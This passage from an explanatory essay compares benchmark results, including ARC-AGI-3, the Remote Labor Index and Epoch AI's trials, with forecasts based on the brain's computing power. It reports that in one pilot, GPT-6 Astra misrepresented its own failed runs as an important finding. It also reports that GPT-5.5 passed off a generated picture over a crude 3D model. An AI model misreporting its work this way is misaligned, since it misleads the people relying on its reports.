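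The number of actions the model took also matters, because a machine could solve such games by trying everything. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, which is much better than a typical person who finished. ARC Prize says it had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could solve the games.

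The result undermines the common objection that machines need far more experience than people to learn anything new, since GPT-6 Astra needed less in these games. But it had already trained on a huge amount of other material, as people begin with evolution and a childhood, so the result shows how quickly it learns a new game, not how efficiently it learned to think. The 99.9% run was also expensive, at $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 human attempts even if every attempt had earned the bonus.

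GPT-6 Astra kept track of the games in its own shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the result but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize, whose games have fixed rules and clear goals, doesn't consider a perfect score proof of AGI.

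### Four results and their support

The same two questions apply to the running robots Lightning and RAIBO2 and to Ace.

| System | Result | Support | What removing it would test | What the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | Half-marathon in 50:26, faster than the human record | Rehearsed course, crew, help after a fall, possibly a fresh battery | Whether it can find its way over new ground, recover from a fall and finish on one charge | It can run faster than any person over this distance on a prepared course with people nearby |
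| RAIBO2 | Marathon on a public road in 4:19:52 on one charge | A person steering, a crew alongside | Whether it can choose a safe path, and how much range the extra computing would cost | It can run a marathon using less energy for its weight than a person |
| Ace | Beat seven of eight professionals at least once in early 2026 | Cameras around the court, very fast reactions, engineers who retrained it between matches | Whether it can play with sight from its own body, at human reaction speed, and adapt during a match | It can return difficult shots at a professional level in a specially equipped room |
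| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | Software that preserves and compresses its reasoning | Whether it can manage with only its own notes (it scored 70.3%) | It can work out unfamiliar games with fixed rules, but loses part of that ability without a good memory |

Of the four systems, only GPT-6.2 Astra has a published result without the support. For the robots, the fourth column lists experiments that engineers could run but apparently haven't. Some would be cheap. For example, Honor could enter Lightning in a road race it hasn't rehearsed, and KAIST could put a navigation computer on RAIBO2 and measure how far it gets. Until engineers run such experiments, we can only guess whether the robots need the help.

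The support also matters more for some claims than for others, because help with one part of a task leaves the evidence about the other parts intact. RAIBO2's human driver has almost no bearing on how efficiently its legs use energy, so the conclusion about energy is secure, but having a driver rules out any conclusion about navigation.

### Judging by the finished work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a client would accept an AI agent's work, regardless of how the agent produced it. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from real freelance projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and jewellery design. Scale AI reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The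 *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported scores of 41.3% for the new model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

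GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and about 21% on freelance work. The people who solved the ARC-AGI-3 games were ordinary members of the public, most of whom couldn't have designed the jewellery either, so the low freelance score alone doesn't show that the model is less able than they were. But the two results do show that a near-perfect score on one test of general intelligence is weak evidence that a model can do paid work.

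In the July tests, each agent could work on a project for up to 24 hours, with more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when the task needed one. A separate agent criticised each draft until it approved the work or the project reached its spending limit, which was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety provided this support because it wanted to measure what agents could do on a real commission without being limited by a weak setup.

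Money is part of the outcome, too. If Fable 5 had used its whole $150 on every project, each acceptable piece of work would have cost

$150 ÷ 0.158 = $949

or several times the median price of a human professional. At the same budget, a rate of 41.3% would bring this down to $363. Many projects cost less than the limit, so the true figures are lower, but they also leave out the cost of checking. A client who can't tell good work from bad has to pay somebody who can.

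Outcomes are hard to check. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people had put it at 6.25%. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures made from it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had come from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, untextured block. A client who wanted only a picture might have been happy, but one who later asked for different tiles would have no detailed model to edit. A test of outcomes can safely ignore how the work was done only if someone inspects everything the client needs, including the parts that don't show at first.

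The index also gives good evidence that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. In the July results, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that take professionals longer, whereas it would have fallen if agents resembled people. Current models finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore declined to summarise the results as the length of task that an agent can handle.

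**AI can meet most of a task's requirements and still fail the task.** Epoch AI tried a similar exercise with work that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

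Some arithmetic shows why meeting most of the requirements may be worth little. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 65%, it meets all ten in

0.65¹⁰ = 1.3%

of attempts. It would need to meet each one about 93% of the time to get everything right in half its attempts. Real requirements aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but the calculation also suggests that usable work could arrive suddenly. A model that improves from 90% to 98% on each requirement goes from finishing 35% of such tasks to 82%. Epoch removed one job from its tests, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time and the staff now partly automate it.

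Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models, along with four others, fell short of the standard for Epoch's employees on the rest of the work. Benchmarks built from realistic tasks can also make AI seem more capable than it is. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from many occupations, while AI's effect on the economy remained small.

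Readers shouldn't take 100% on the Remote Labor Index as the human level either. If a second professional did every project, evaluators would surely prefer the original work on some of them. Buckner's warning applies because evaluators compare the agents' work with that of whoever got the job and finished it. On the other hand, a freelance project has a clear brief and a definite end, unlike most jobs, and an employee also has to learn over months what a particular company wants. So succeeding on 41.3% of these projects is far from being able to do 41.3% of anyone's job.

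### Can the brain tell us when AI will reach human level?

Some forecasters have estimated how much computing the brain does and predicted that human-level AI would arrive when machines could do as much. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the requirement at 10 trillion operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach it by 2010. They reached it several years early. By the end of 2010 the fastest supercomputer could do more than 200 times as much, but nobody knew how to write a program with human abilities.

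Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed forecast of this kind. Cotra wanted to date *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The important quantity was the computing needed to train such a system, and biology suggested several possible values. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 10⁹ seconds, or 30 years, performs

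10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

which is the estimate based on a human lifetime. At the other end, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹. That would be the relevant number if engineers had to repeat evolution's search to find a good design.

Most of Cotra's weight, 65%, went to estimates in between, which assume a neural network of roughly the brain's computing power and ask how long it would take to train:

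training operations = operations per second of thought × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A lesson here is the amount of activity a network needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. Feedback is almost immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, an illustrative 10¹³ one-second lessons would take 10²⁹ operations, and one-hour lessons would take 3,600 times as many. Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5% and the evolution estimate 10%. After allowing for cheaper chips, better methods and larger budgets, the report reached a median date of about 2050.

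Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). His main objection is that a machine will use resources differently from a brain, so we can't infer how much it will need from how much a brain uses. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted human-level AI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. Yudkowsky sees no better reason to base a prediction on the number of operations a brain performs. The number a machine needs depends on what its designers know, and we can't use biology to predict what they will know in a given year.

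Language models have since illustrated this objection. Llama 3 has less than a thousandth as many connections as a brain but trained on vastly more words than a child hears, so it relies far less on network size and far more on experience. The objection also applies to Daniel Kokotajlo's argument from engine power, because the power a plane needs depends on its wings.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defended the forecast as better for setting bounds than for picking a year. If machines can do what brains do with no more computing than evolution used, a very late date becomes harder to believe. That is a fair use of the numbers, but a range of 17 powers of ten is compatible with almost any date this century.

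Cotra moved the forecast's median to about 2040 in a 2022 update. The 2020 report expected better methods to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, which now looks clearly too slow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that this had happened about every eight months. Over five years, that rate cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 180, compared with a factor of four if it halves every two and a half years.

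The lifetime estimate, by contrast, was too low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 could not do most of what an adult can. Three years later, models trained with about 10²⁶ operations were solving famous mathematical problems and completing a large minority of the freelance projects. Their training used perhaps five times as much computing as GPT-4's, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods, better data and more computing while the models work, none of which is included in a count of the brain's operations.

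Transformative AI in Cotra's sense had not arrived by the end of 2026, so 2050 could still prove right. But it looks late given how much models could already do with a tiny fraction of the computing that most of Cotra's estimates called for. Yudkowsky was right that the yardstick was unreliable, but offered no other method of dating human-level AI. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index at least measure the work itself, and the best score on that index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. No estimate of the brain's computing power could have predicted that rise, and the rise doesn't show whether AI will need one more year or ten to complete the remaining projects.
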